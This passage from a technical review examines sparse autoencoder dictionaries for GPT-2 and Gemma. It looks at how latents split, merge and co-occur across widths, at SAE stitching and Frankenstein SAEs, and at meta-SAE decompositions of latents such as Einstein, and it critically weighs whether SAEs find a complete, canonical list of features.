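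In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a child can have more than one parent. Leask and colleagues found wide latents with high similarity to several narrow ones, and suggest that the wide latents are interpolations or compositions of their parents. A latent for blue squares, for example, might have both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent as parents. The merging that Bricken and colleagues saw also does not fit a tree, in which every child has exactly one parent. If the families did form a tree, a narrow dictionary would be a coarse version of a wide one, and choosing a width would mean choosing a level of detail.

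The threshold makes such latents hard to find. Suppose the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and the "blue square" direction is an equal mixture of them. Its similarity to each is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, just above the threshold. If the mixture is slightly uneven, with 55% of its squared length along "blue" and 45% along "square", the similarities are 0.74 and 0.67, and the second falls below the threshold. An equal mixture of three directions at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would look like a latent with no precursors in the narrow dictionary.

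Parents are easier to detect when their directions are similar. If two parent directions have a similarity of 0.3, an equal mixture of them has a similarity of 0.81 to each. Families with several parents are therefore likely to involve related concepts, and counting them probably gives a poor estimate of how often wide latents combine narrow ones. These families are enough to rule out a pure tree, but measuring composition requires a method that can use several directions at once.

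### Weekdays, months and years

The days of the week are a convenient test because everyone agrees on what the parts are. The 2024 post *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* traced them through the width series. The researchers gave GPT-2 prompts containing the names of days and collected the latents that responded strongly. A latent counted as representing a single day only if that day was the strongest token in each of the latent's top 20 examples.

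The 768-latent SAE had one weekday latent, which fired on all seven days. Bussmann and Leask reported in the comments on their post that in the 49,152-latent SAE, this latent had split into latents for individual days and some that responded to several days. The widest SAE had ten weekday latents. Seven fired on one day each, and three still fired on all seven days.

The direction of the narrow SAE's single weekday latent lies close to the average of the individual-day latents' directions. We can think of each day's direction as a part shared by all weekdays plus a part specific to that day. An SAE with only one weekday latent does best by representing the shared part and leaving the specific part as error, while an SAE with seven can represent both.

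The calendar study examined this arrangement with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In a plot of the weekday latents from all eight SAEs, latents for the same day clustered together, even when they came from SAEs of different widths. This is some of the best evidence in the series for stable features, at least once a dictionary is wide enough to separate the days. Months split in much the same way, from one latent in the narrowest SAE into specific latents in the wider ones.

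Even the days of the week don't produce a clean list. A strict catalogue would have one general entry for weekdays, seven entries for individual days, or perhaps both. The widest SAE has three general latents, and nothing in our ordinary understanding of the week explains why there are three.

Calendar years separate much less cleanly than the days of the week. Most year latents fire on a range of years or on some other pattern, such as the beginnings and ends of decades. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few latents for single years, and these are mainly for recent years, while earlier years stay grouped together. This is plausibly because each earlier year appears less often in the training text, so a separate latent for it would reduce the SAE's loss only slightly. If so, how finely a dictionary splits features depends on how common they are in the training data as well as on what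 the model represents. At 98,304 latents, the days of the week have fully separated but the years have not, and no single width splits every family of features equally far.

When the year latents were plotted along their two main directions of variation, they fell in chronological order around an arc, a pattern that no single latent captured. Latents not explicitly about dates were then added to the same plot. One for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The order was imperfect, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same point and "knight" much earlier. A person had also chosen the labelled latents because they had a clear historical period, so the plot illustrates the ordering but doesn't measure its accuracy.

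Still, the timeline is a problem for the idea of a list. It was visible only in how the latents lay relative to one another, not in any single latent or in a principal component of the whole decoder. If GPT-2 uses this ordering, an account of the model that listed its latents one by one would leave it out. An attempt to find more such structures by automatically clustering the decoder directions recovered the years but not the weekdays or months, and most of the clusters had no interpretable main directions. Little time had been spent refining the method, so these results are weak evidence about how common such structures are.

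### Alternatives or parts of a mixture?

When one latent splits into three, the new latents could be alternative subtypes of the original, with only one active at a time, or they could work together, as red, green and blue do to make most colours on a display. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post raised this question and proposed counting how often the latents fire on the same token, which should be rare for alternatives and common for latents that jointly span a space.

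Each latent can have its own entry in a list if the latents are alternatives. If they are coordinates, the meaningful unit is the space they span, which a different set of directions could describe equally well.

The reader predicted that a somewhat wider SAE should have three weekday latents that mix, and a much wider one should have seven that do not. Earlier work had found the seven days arranged in a circle, which needs a plane, and non-negative mixtures of three latents are enough to cover a plane. A plot that Bussmann and Leask shared did have one dot, three dots and seven dots, but the three were multi-day latents from the same wide SAE as the seven, not an intermediate stage. Weekdays seem to combine both patterns. The seven single-day latents are alternatives, but the general latents that fire on all days must often be active alongside them.

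Clarke and colleagues ran the counting test on a larger scale in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), using all but the widest of the eight SAEs in the width series. They also studied SAEs from other sites, including layer 0 of GPT-2 small and several layers of Gemma 2 2B, so some of their examples come from activations that Leask and colleagues did not study.

For each pair of latents, they counted the tokens on which both were active and compared the count with the number expected by chance. For example, two independent latents that fire on 2% and 3% of tokens would fire together on 0.06%. In GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise. In the wider SAEs, about 30 of the roughly 43 latents active on each token passed this cutoff, so about 13 of the latents counted in L0 were only weakly active.

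To find groups, they computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of latents, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. If two latents fire on 100 tokens each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or one third. This measure keeps a latent that fires almost everywhere from appearing closely tied to everything. They then removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 members.

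Most latents had no strong links. Many pairs occurred together less often than chance would predict, and a minority occurred together more often. In wider SAEs, latents occurred together less often and formed fewer, smaller groups. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that latents in wide SAEs are easier to interpret individually.

Part of the trend is arithmetic. The 768-latent SAE has about 295,000 possible pairs of latents and the 49,152-latent SAE has about 1.2 billion, but the number of pairs active on a typical token rises only from about 600 to about 880. Whatever the latents represent, the average pair therefore goes from firing together about once every 500 tokens to less than once every million. The comparison with chance is more informative, and it also showed Clarke and colleagues fewer latents with excess co-occurrence in the wider SAEs. Their group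 sizes are harder to compare across widths because the cutoff for a strong link depended on the 200-member limit and could differ between SAEs.

Some groups of latents in the series' 24,576-latent SAE look like shared spaces. Five latents fire inside the random-looking endings of shortened web addresses, mostly on tokens of one or two characters. Four are active at different distances from the start of the ending, and their combination may indicate a character's position more precisely than any one latent does. Clarke and colleagues had not yet tested how accurately the position can be recovered. They also note that a wider SAE might give each position its own latent, in which case the combination would result from the SAE's limited width and not from how GPT-2 represents position.

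Another group of five latents activates on the word "how". Different latents dominate when the word introduces a degree ("how difficult this issue is"), a manner ("how doctors can ethically") or a question ("How did you guys meet?"). Several are active together in ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you". A wider dictionary would not necessarily remove this overlap, because the ambiguity is in the language itself.

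The clearest mixture is in Gemma 2 2B, not GPT-2. One latent is strongest on "some of" and another on "all of". Both are active on phrases in between, with "many of" activating the first more and "almost all of" activating the second more. A similar group of latents in a sparser SAE of the same width separated the categories more sharply, which again suggests that the sparsity setting affects whether a dictionary contains mixtures or alternatives.

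Clarke and colleagues found a weekday group too, but in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Seven of its eight latents fire on one day each. The eighth fires alongside the day's own latent when the name has no space before it, because GPT-2 uses different tokens for words with and without a leading space. Viewed alone, the eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday. Clarke and colleagues identified it as a modifier only by looking at which latents were active with it, so anyone labelling this dictionary one entry at a time would have mislabelled it.

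## Do narrow dictionaries miss features that wider ones find?

If a wider dictionary only split a narrower one's latents into finer versions, the narrow dictionary would still cover everything, but coarsely. It would be incomplete only if the wider one also represented things missing from the narrow one. Bussmann and Leask tested this in July 2024 by moving latents from one trained SAE into another and measuring whether the reconstruction improved, a method they called SAE stitching. Leask and colleagues later used the results as their main evidence against completeness.

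### How to move a latent between SAEs

Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum over latents, it is easy to add one more term. To add latent j from a wide SAE to a narrow one, compute

x̂ = x̂_narrow + f_j(x) d_j

Here x̂_narrow is the narrow SAE's reconstruction, d_j is the new latent's decoder direction, and f_j(x) is the activation its original encoder computes from x. Adding the latent requires no training. Its weights can be used unchanged because both SAEs read from and write to the same 768-dimensional space.

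Leask and colleagues also give a general formula, which combines any set L₀ of latents from one SAE with any set L₁ from another:

x̂ = α b₀ + (1 − α) b₁ + Σ_{i in L₀} f₀ᵢ(x) d₀ᵢ + Σ_{j in L₁} f₁ⱼ(x) d₁ⱼ

The two decoder biases are b₀ and b₁, and α is the share of latents that come from the first SAE, |L₀| / (|L₀| + |L₁|). If the hybrid contains 768 narrow latents and 657 wide ones, α is 0.54.

Mixing the SAEs' biases could itself change the reconstruction error. However, the biases of the GPT-2 SAEs are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 and lengths that differ by less than 0.1%. Replacing one SAE's bias with another's had a negligible effect on reconstruction. Changes in MSE after stitching therefore come from the latents.

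Adding a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one can make the reconstruction worse if the narrow SAE already has a similar latent. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an activation contains a component of size f along a direction d. The narrow SAE has one latent near d, with cosine similarity c, which captures as much of the component as it can. This leaves a squared error of (1 − c²)f². If we add a wide latent that reproduces the whole component, the narrow latent's contribution becomes surplus and the squared error becomes c²f². Adding the latent therefore reduces the error only if c² is below ½, or c is below about 0.707.

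For example, suppose f is 10. If the closest narrow latent has a similarity of 0.3, the added latent cuts the squared error from 91 to 9. If the similarity is 0.9, the error rises from 19 to 81, because the hybrid represents nearly the same thing twice.

### The cosine test

Testing every combination of latents from two SAEs would take far too much computation. Leask and colleagues instead classify each latent in the wider SAE by the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrower SAE. If that similarity is above 0.7, they call the latent a reconstruction latent. Otherwise, they call it a novel latent.

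"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares decoder directions because a latent's decoder determines its effect on the reconstruction. The encoder must both detect the feature and avoid interference from other latents, so two latents for the same feature could have quite different encoder weights.

The test compares each latent in the 1,536-latent SAE with every latent in the 768-latent SAE and records the highest similarity, which gives 1,536 values. The reverse comparison gives 768 values, and would show which narrow latents have no close match in the wide SAE.

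The break-even point in the simplified case is close to this threshold only because the case assumes that only one narrow latent helps capture the component. Several narrow latents could together capture most of it even if each lies far from d.

### Adding 1,536 latents one at a time

In the main experiment, Bussmann and Leask added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and measured the change in MSE.

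| | Lowers MSE | Raises MSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The threshold correctly predicts the direction of the change for 1,226 of the 1,536 latents, or 80%. Predicting "lowers MSE" every time would be right for 59%. The threshold is much more reliable for novel latents, 96% of which lower MSE, than for reconstruction latents, 68% of which raise it. (The post's summary says that about 35% of the wide latents are novel, but 657 out of 1,536 is 43%.)

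Most reconstruction latents raise MSE for the same reason as in the simplified case. The narrow SAE already represents their information, so the hybrid overshoots. The 281 that lower MSE are harder to explain. They make up 31% of all the latents that lower it, so the number of novel latents may understate how many wide latents carry information the narrow SAE lacks. A wide latent with a similarity of 0.75 to its closest match still has 44% of its squared length outside that match's direction.

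Some of the 281 may help without contributing any new information. The L1 penalty makes activations too small, and a near-duplicate latent can make up part of the shortfall. If every activation in the simplified case were 10% too small, the break-even similarity would rise from 0.71 to 0.78.

Some of the 29 novel latents that raise MSE may be mixtures of several narrow latents, which the cosine test can misclassify as new. The MSE test is better at detecting mixtures, because adding one counts its parts twice and raises the error. Since so few novel latents raise MSE, most of those at this first doubling are probably more than recombinations of latents in the narrow SAE.

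A latent that the test labels "novel" may still be only partly new. In the simplified case, adding a latent lowers the error as long as more than half of its squared length is missing from the reconstruction, and the narrow SAE may already have captured the rest.

Adding all 657 novel latents at once lowers MSE by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The trained 1,536-latent SAE reaches 2.22, so the novel latents provide roughly half of the improvement from doubling the width.

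However, the hybrid uses too many active latents to be a good SAE. It has 1,425 latents, and Bussmann and Leask give an L0 of 53.1 for a stitched SAE of this size, compared with 35.2 for the 768-latent SAE. The ordinary 1,536-latent SAE achieves a lower error with only 39.5 active latents. The evidence that information was missing still stands, but adding latents is an inefficient way to supply it.

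### The "make sure" latent

One of the novel latents activates on the phrase "make sure". Bussmann and Leask list its three closest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE. The first responds to words such as "suggest", "note" and "report" (a similarity of 0.352), the second to "surely", "no doubt" and "probably" (0.301), and the third to "protect", "security" and "privacy" (0.299). Each is loosely related to making sure of something, but none is a broader version of it. Even if the three directions were at right angles, they would account for only about 30% of the squared length of the "make sure" direction.

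To see what the narrow SAE loses, the researchers compared MSE on text where this latent is active and text where it is not.

| Width | MSE when the latent is inactive | MSE when it is active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs have higher reconstruction error where the latent is active, so this text is harder to reconstruct even with a dedicated latent. But the narrow SAE's error rises twice as much as the wide SAE's. Averaging over all 657 novel latents gives a similar pattern.

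I would put less weight on this comparison than on the results of adding the latents directly. The text was chosen so that a latent in the wide SAE fires on it, so I would expect the wide SAE to do relatively well there. The same comparison for reconstruction latents would be a useful control, because the gap between the SAEs should be smaller if the narrow SAE already has a good match for those latents.

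A narrow SAE can also contain traces of a feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents will mix some of such a feature into the latent for a correlated feature, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

Their test also adds latents to a trained SAE, but they continue training afterwards. They add 64 latents and train the enlarged SAE on more text, alongside a copy without the new latents. They measure how far the old decoder directions have moved along the new ones, and subtract the movement expected along random directions. The result should be about zero if the old latents contained nothing of the new features. It was above zero at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536, and much higher at widths of 4,096 and below.

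In one example from Gemma 2 2B, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Among the original latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, lost the most in the new latent's direction. Before the change, the "rel" latent had apparently represented part of the CSS feature.

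Hedging probably makes stitching understate the benefit of a dedicated latent. In Bussmann and Leask's experiment, the narrow SAE's latents stay fixed, so adding the dedicated latent duplicates any trace of the feature they already contain. Further training could remove the duplicate.

### Swapping families and interpolating between widths

Adding latents alone won't turn a narrow SAE into a wide one, because the reconstruction latents would mostly duplicate what the narrow SAE already has, so they have to replace existing latents. Leask and colleagues replace one family of latents at a time, removing all of its narrow latents and inserting all of its wide ones.

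A transition from one width to the next therefore has two stages:

1. Add the novel latents to the narrow SAE one by one. MSE falls and L0 rises.
2. Swap the families of reconstruction latents one by one. L0 falls.

They applied this procedure four times, going from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. This produced a fairly smooth path through the five SAEs, with many hybrids in between that have different combinations of width, MSE and L0.

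In the first transition, adding the novel latents raises L0 by about 18. The complete 1,536-latent SAE has an L0 of 39.5, so its 879 reconstruction latents must account for the other 22 or so. The swaps use them to replace 768 narrow latents with an L0 of 35. The reconstruction latents therefore represent similar information with more latents in total but fewer active at once.

Because the method replaces whole families of latents, it often can't identify the replacement for a particular latent. If a wide latent has two narrow parents, the swap must include both parents and any other latents connected to them. A successful swap therefore shows that one group can replace another, but not that any single wide latent is a refined version of any single narrow one.

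### Do the swaps improve reconstruction?

The published accounts seem to disagree on whether the second stage lowers MSE. Bussmann and Leask wrote that most swaps raise MSE individually, and a plot in the appendix of the 2025 paper also shows that swaps generally raise it. But the caption of that paper's main interpolation plot says both stages improve MSE on average. An earlier workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), went further, describing an interpolation with "monotonically decreasing reconstruction error".

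The claim about the average follows largely from the MSE before and after the swaps. After the additions in the first transition, MSE is about 2.45. Once the wide SAE's latents have replaced all the narrow ones, the hybrid is the 1,536-latent SAE, which has an MSE of 2.22. The swaps must therefore lower MSE by about 0.23 in total, so the average change per swap is negative even if most swaps raise MSE.

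Most swaps could raise MSE while the total falls in two ways. A few swaps might produce large improvements that outweigh many small losses. The appendix plot omits the outliers, so it can't rule this out. The effect of a swap might also depend on which swaps came before it. Training fits an SAE's latents to one another, and a family placed in an otherwise narrow SAE has lost the latents it was trained with. Two swaps could each raise the error alone but lower it together.

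Either way, the interpolation is weak evidence that reconstruction latents represent their inputs more accurately than the latents they replace. Individual swaps usually reduce accuracy, though the appendix plot shows that they almost always make the activations sparser (lower L0). The word "monotonically" is too strong if it means that every swap lowers the error.

None of this affects the argument about completeness, which depends on the latents added in the first stage.

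### A different threshold for Gemma

Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Gemma Scope SAEs to check that the result held beyond GPT-2 small. These SAEs have 16,384 and 32,768 latents and decompose the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their MSEs are 1.72 and 1.59. Again, adding a latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one tended to lower the error if the narrower SAE had no close match for it, and to raise the error if it did. The team could also interpolate smoothly between the two SAEs. Bussmann and Leask reported similar results for a pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-410M.

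The dividing line for Gemma was at a similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for GPT-2. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its closest match would therefore be novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent in Gemma. Using 0.7 for both models would have labelled many Gemma latents as novel even though they make the reconstruction worse.

The lower threshold suggests that the narrow Gemma SAE spreads information over more latents. A match with a similarity of 0.4 covers only 16% of a latent's squared length. In the simplified case, an added latent starts to do harm once the narrow SAE captures half of that squared length, so other latents would have to capture another 34%. Differences in how the two sets of SAEs were trained could also contribute, for example if activations in the GPT-2 SAEs are further below their proper size.

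Researchers have to calibrate the cosine test for each pair of SAEs by adding latents and measuring MSE. The calibrated test can then classify the remaining latents with little compute. Researchers can't directly compare the percentage of novel latents in one model with the percentage in another.

### Frankenstein SAEs

If narrow SAEs lack some features and wide ones waste latents on splitting others, one could try to build a better dictionary from several widths. A commenter on the 2024 post thought this was promising, arguing that any single SAE will split some features too finely and miss others that are too rare. Bussmann and Leask had already tried it and called the results Frankenstein's SAEs.

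They started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the wider ones in order, adding only latents whose similarity to every latent already in the collection was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens and left the encoders unchanged.

The retraining was necessary because two latents that pass the test can still have a similarity of almost 0.7, and a collection drawn from many widths contains many partial overlaps. Without retraining, the hybrid overpredicts the shared directions, and its performance starts to get worse as it includes latents from more widths.

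With retraining, a Frankenstein SAE of 40,214 latents had a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE of 98,304. But it didn't take much less compute to make, because it required first training the seven SAEs from 768 to 49,152 latents, with 97,536 latents in total, nearly as many as the widest SAE.

The larger problem is sparsity, because the procedure keeps adding latents and never makes the swaps that would bring L0 back down. At 10,485 latents, the Frankenstein SAE has an L0 of 109.7, while the ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents has about 44. Training an SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also lower MSE and raise L0. Bussmann and Leask accepted the commenter's advice to judge MSE and L0 together. They did not claim that stitching improves the best available trade-off between the two, though tentative experiments suggested that a stitched SAE might be a good starting point for full retraining.

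They also questioned whether a low L0 should be a goal. They see it mainly as a proxy for interpretability, and think stitching doesn't change how interpretable the latents are. Each latent keeps its encoder, so it fires on the same text as before.

I find this only partly convincing. Someone who wants to explain what the model represents at one token would have to read about 110 latents instead of 44, and many of them would partly repeat one another. That repetition is a serious defect in a canonical list. The latents also change somewhat during retraining. In two examples from the post, the retrained decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.73 or 0.74 to the original. Bussmann and Leask say that both latents remained clearly interpretable, with similar meanings, and that the first still promotes largely the same next tokens. If so, a latent can turn by more than 40 degrees, almost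 enough for the cosine test to classify it as novel, without much change in its apparent meaning. This is another reason not to treat 0.7 as a natural boundary between features.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later developed more formal ways to combine SAEs. Bagging averages separately trained SAEs, while boosting trains each new SAE on the error left by the earlier ones. Boosting addresses the double counting during training, because reproducing what the earlier SAEs already captured doesn't help a new SAE reduce the remaining error.

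### From novel latents to an incomplete list

The novel latents that lower MSE show that the 768-latent SAE lacks information the wider one has, so the smaller SAE fails the completeness test. Leask and colleagues also found novel latents at each of the next three doublings and in Gemma, so the problem is not limited to an unusually small dictionary.

Another commenter on the 2024 post argued that a single-layer encoder is too weak to find the best set of activations for a given dictionary, which adds an error of unknown size. If so, some of the benefit of adding a latent to a narrow SAE might come from correcting its poor encoder rather than from supplying a missing feature. Someone replying in the same thread defended simple encoders, arguing that the language model itself has to be able to extract the features.

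A narrow dictionary is "incomplete" here if it has no sparse way to represent a feature. Its 768 latents could in principle reconstruct almost anything in a 768-dimensional space if enough of them were active with suitable weights, but an SAE is supposed to use only a few at a time. No narrow latent has a cosine similarity above 0.352 with the "make sure" feature, so even a perfect encoder would probably need several latents to express it.

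The importance of the missing features is harder to establish. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* warns that researchers may be using SAEs that lack features crucial to the task they are studying. This concern is reasonable, but a lower MSE alone doesn't show that the missing features are crucial. A feature may also be important even if the dictionary has no latent for it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions on which features an optimal dictionary can leave in its error, and attributes such omissions to the training objective.

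If a canonical list of features existed, we would also expect narrow dictionaries to miss some of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that atomic features exist, and their theory predicts that a small dictionary will recover only the most common ones. On this view, the novel latents are the next most common features on the canonical list, and widening the dictionary is the right way to find them. The stitching results are compatible with both this theory and the view that no such list exists.

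If the share of novel latents fell as dictionaries got wider, that would suggest that few new features were left to find. The sizes of the Frankenstein SAEs allow a rough check. In the first step, 43% of the wider SAE's latents are novel. Growing the collection from 1,425 latents to 10,485 apparently used the SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents, and about 42% of their latents were novel. For the SAEs with 24,576 and 49,152 latents, the share is about 40%. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain why so many latents are novel, since Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents when they compared SAEs of equal width.

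These percentages barely fall, but they measure how many latents have low similarity to existing ones, not how many reduce error. At large widths, more of these latents may be combinations of several existing ones, which the cosine test wrongly counts as new features. Repeating the one-at-a-time MSE test on the widest pairs would show how many of the latents add information.

Stitching cannot establish that the 98,304-latent SAE is complete, because it detects a missing feature only if another dictionary has a latent for it, and the series contains no wider SAE. Even if a wider SAE had no novel latents, both might lack the same features. Such features could account for some of the remaining MSE of 1.14, though some of it could also be error that no additional latent would remove.

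## Can the latents of a wide dictionary be broken down further?

The cosine test can misclassify a combination of several latents from a narrower SAE as a novel latent. For example, the SAE with 49,152 latents has one that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its closest match in the 3,072-latent SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.39, so it would count as novel. But its closest matches there respond to physics, scientists, prominent figures and Germany, so the smaller SAE may already represent much of "Einstein" across several latents.

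Bart and colleagues looked for such combinations in 2024 by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions. The latents of a meta-SAE are called meta-latents. Leask and colleagues later used the results as their main evidence that SAE latents are not atomic.

### Training an SAE on another SAE

A meta-SAE learns from a finished SAE's decoder matrix, without using text or model activations. Each latent's decoder direction is one training example, so the 49,152-latent SAE provides 49,152 examples.

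The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents. For each decoder direction d, its encoder activates a few of them, and its decoder adds them up:

d ≈ g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + … + b

The m's are the directions of the active meta-latents, the g's are their activations, and b is a bias. The meta-SAE has to find components that many latents share, because there are about 21 decoder directions for every meta-latent, too many to store separately.

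On average, four meta-latents are active per direction. Leask and colleagues expected latents to have few parts, but not all the same number, which ruled out TopK because it fixes the number of active latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero, both perform poorly with so few active latents and take trial and error to reach a chosen sparsity.

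They therefore developed BatchTopK, which later got its own paper, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations, wherever they fall. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has three inputs, with these activations:

- 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6
- 0.5 and 0.1
- 0.4 and 0.2

BatchTopK keeps the six largest values, which leaves the three inputs with four, one and one active latents. TopK would have kept two for each input, discarding 0.7 and 0.6 but keeping 0.1 and 0.2.

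This makes the result for one input depend on the others in its batch, which is awkward after training. A fixed threshold then replaces the batch-dependent rule. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

Leask and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed GPT-2 activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity. It used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. These tests averaged 16, 32 or 64 active latents, so they only indirectly support using BatchTopK with four.

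The two accounts of the meta-SAE differ on how long it was trained. Bart and colleagues report 2,000 batches of 16,384 directions, or about 667 passes through the data. Leask and colleagues report 2,000 passes with batches of 4,096, which is three times as much data and twelve times as many updates. Both list essentially the same parts for their example latents, so they may be describing the same meta-SAE, and one of them may have misreported the training length.

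The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Using the average direction for every latent would explain 0%, and perfect reconstruction would explain 100%.

### The Einstein latent and some less tidy ones

Bart and colleagues give the following decomposition of the Einstein latent. (Their text mentions five meta-latents, but their table has six.)

| Meta-latent | Activation |
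|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, locations and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Most of these are facts about Einstein, but the last is about how his name is spelled. The physics is also slightly inaccurate, because Einstein is better known for relativity than for electricity. Bart and colleagues point out that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts. A meta-SAE with only 2,304 entries may have no room for them and have to use the closest common topic instead.

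None of the six meta-latents dominates, and together they leave much of the Einstein direction unexplained. If their directions had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, their weighted sum would have a squared length of 0.37, compared with 1 for the Einstein direction. The meta-latents probably overlap somewhat, and an average cosine similarity of 0.1 between them would raise the squared length to about 0.55.

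Other decompositions are harder to read as definitions. The latent for the Android operating system has three meta-latents: mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The last is an association rather than part of what "Android" means, presumably because much of the technology industry is in California, including Google, which develops Android. The rugby latent has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with "R", and activities or processes in general.

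Bart and colleagues describe these examples as "slightly cherry-picked", but they also show two that they selected at random. One fires on phrases such as "parted ways" and "parted company". Its meta-latents cover:

- ending or stopping (0.35)
- phrases such as "square off" and "iron out" (0.27)
- words related to "part", "portion" and "piece" (0.27)
- crossings and boundaries, probably because they help to predict words such as "path" and "road" (0.23)
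- collaborations (0.18)

This decomposition mixes the meaning of the phrase with the form of the word and the words likely to come next. That makes sense for a language model, whose activations have to represent the current word and help predict the next token. But it means the parts of a latent need not be parts of a concept in the ordinary sense.

The other random example, a latent for phrases such as "sheet of" and "wall of", has three meta-latents for different uses of "of", one for physical descriptions, and one for "user prompts with 'to'". The last has no obvious connection to these phrases.

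Some meta-latents have no clear meaning. The average meta-latent is active on about 85 of the 49,152 latents, but the most common one is active on nearly a thousand (2%). Bart and colleagues could not interpret that one and suggest that it may represent an average of whatever the other meta-latents explain poorly.

### Can the parts identify the latent?

Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions on a larger scale with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The procedure had three steps:

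1. GPT-4o-mini described each SAE latent after reading texts that activate it to different degrees.
2. It described each meta-latent after reading the descriptions and top examples of the SAE latents on which that meta-latent is active.
3. For a given SAE latent, it read the descriptions of the active meta-latents and chose the best match from five SAE latent descriptions. One was correct and the other four belonged to random latents.

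GPT-4o-mini chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly selected latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents are therefore not arbitrary, and their descriptions usually contain enough information to distinguish a latent from unrelated ones.

This test is fairly easy for a decomposition to pass. Knowing that one part concerns sport is often enough to pick rugby out from four random alternatives. The test doesn't penalise wrong or superfluous parts, so the Android latent could pass even though one of its parts concerns Californian cities. It also doesn't show that the parts are simpler than the whole. A list of Einstein's nearest neighbours, such as Edison and Newton, would probably identify the Einstein latent just as well, even though Edison is not a component of Einstein.

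The test is also somewhat circular, because the latent being tested contributed to the descriptions of its own meta-latents. The effect should be small when a meta-latent is active on 85 latents, but could be larger when it is active on only a few. A harder test would draw the wrong answers from closely related latents and describe the meta-latents without using the latent being tested.

### Are meta-latents the latents of a narrower SAE?

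Germany, science and fame are common topics, so an ordinary SAE of modest width should have latents for them too. Bart and colleagues therefore compared the Einstein meta-latents with the latents closest to Einstein in the 3,072-latent SAE:

| Latent in the 3,072-wide SAE | Similarity to the Einstein latent |
|---|---|
| Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
| Science and scientists | 0.39 |
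| Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

Four of the six have an obvious counterpart among the meta-latents, though the counterparts are not always identical. For example, the narrow SAE's astronomy latent fires mostly on the Moon, Earth, planets and asteroids, while the astronomy meta-latent also covers galaxies, black holes, astronauts and *Star Wars*.

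The 49,152-latent SAE is a worse source of parts for its own latents. The latents closest to its Einstein latent include "physics" (0.50), Edison (0.47), and writers and philosophers such as Melville and Locke (0.45). Several of these are other people rather than properties of Einstein.

The similarity extends beyond the Einstein example. Many meta-latents have a match above 0.7 in the 3,072-latent SAE but none in the 49,152-latent SAE. Meta-latents also overlap less with one another than the wide SAE's latents do, but the small size of their dictionary explains this, because the latents of the 3,072-latent SAE overlap about as little. The lower overlap is therefore not evidence that meta-latents are more basic.

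Bart and colleagues then replaced the meta-latents with ordinary latents. For each meta-latent, they found the most similar decoder direction among the four SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents. They put these directions in the meta-SAE's decoder and retrained its encoder for 5,000 passes. The modified meta-SAE reconstructed the wide SAE's decoder directions only slightly less well than the original.

They also ran a baseline with random directions. This control matters because an encoder with 2,304 directions to choose from will find some that fit by chance. In 768 dimensions, though, these chance fits are poor. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a vector's squared length.

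Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones. The replacement result supports a slightly weaker claim, because Bart and colleagues chose the substitutes from a pool of 11,520 latents for their similarity to meta-latents that already worked. The result shows that suitable parts exist in the narrow SAEs, but it does not show that any one narrow SAE contains all of them.

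Another comparison gave a weaker match. Bart and colleagues drew two graphs of the 49,152 latents. The first linked two latents if they shared a meta-latent. The second linked two latents if both were similar enough to the same latent in the 3,072-wide SAE, with the cutoff set so that both graphs had the same number of links. Only 28.92% of the links appeared in both graphs.

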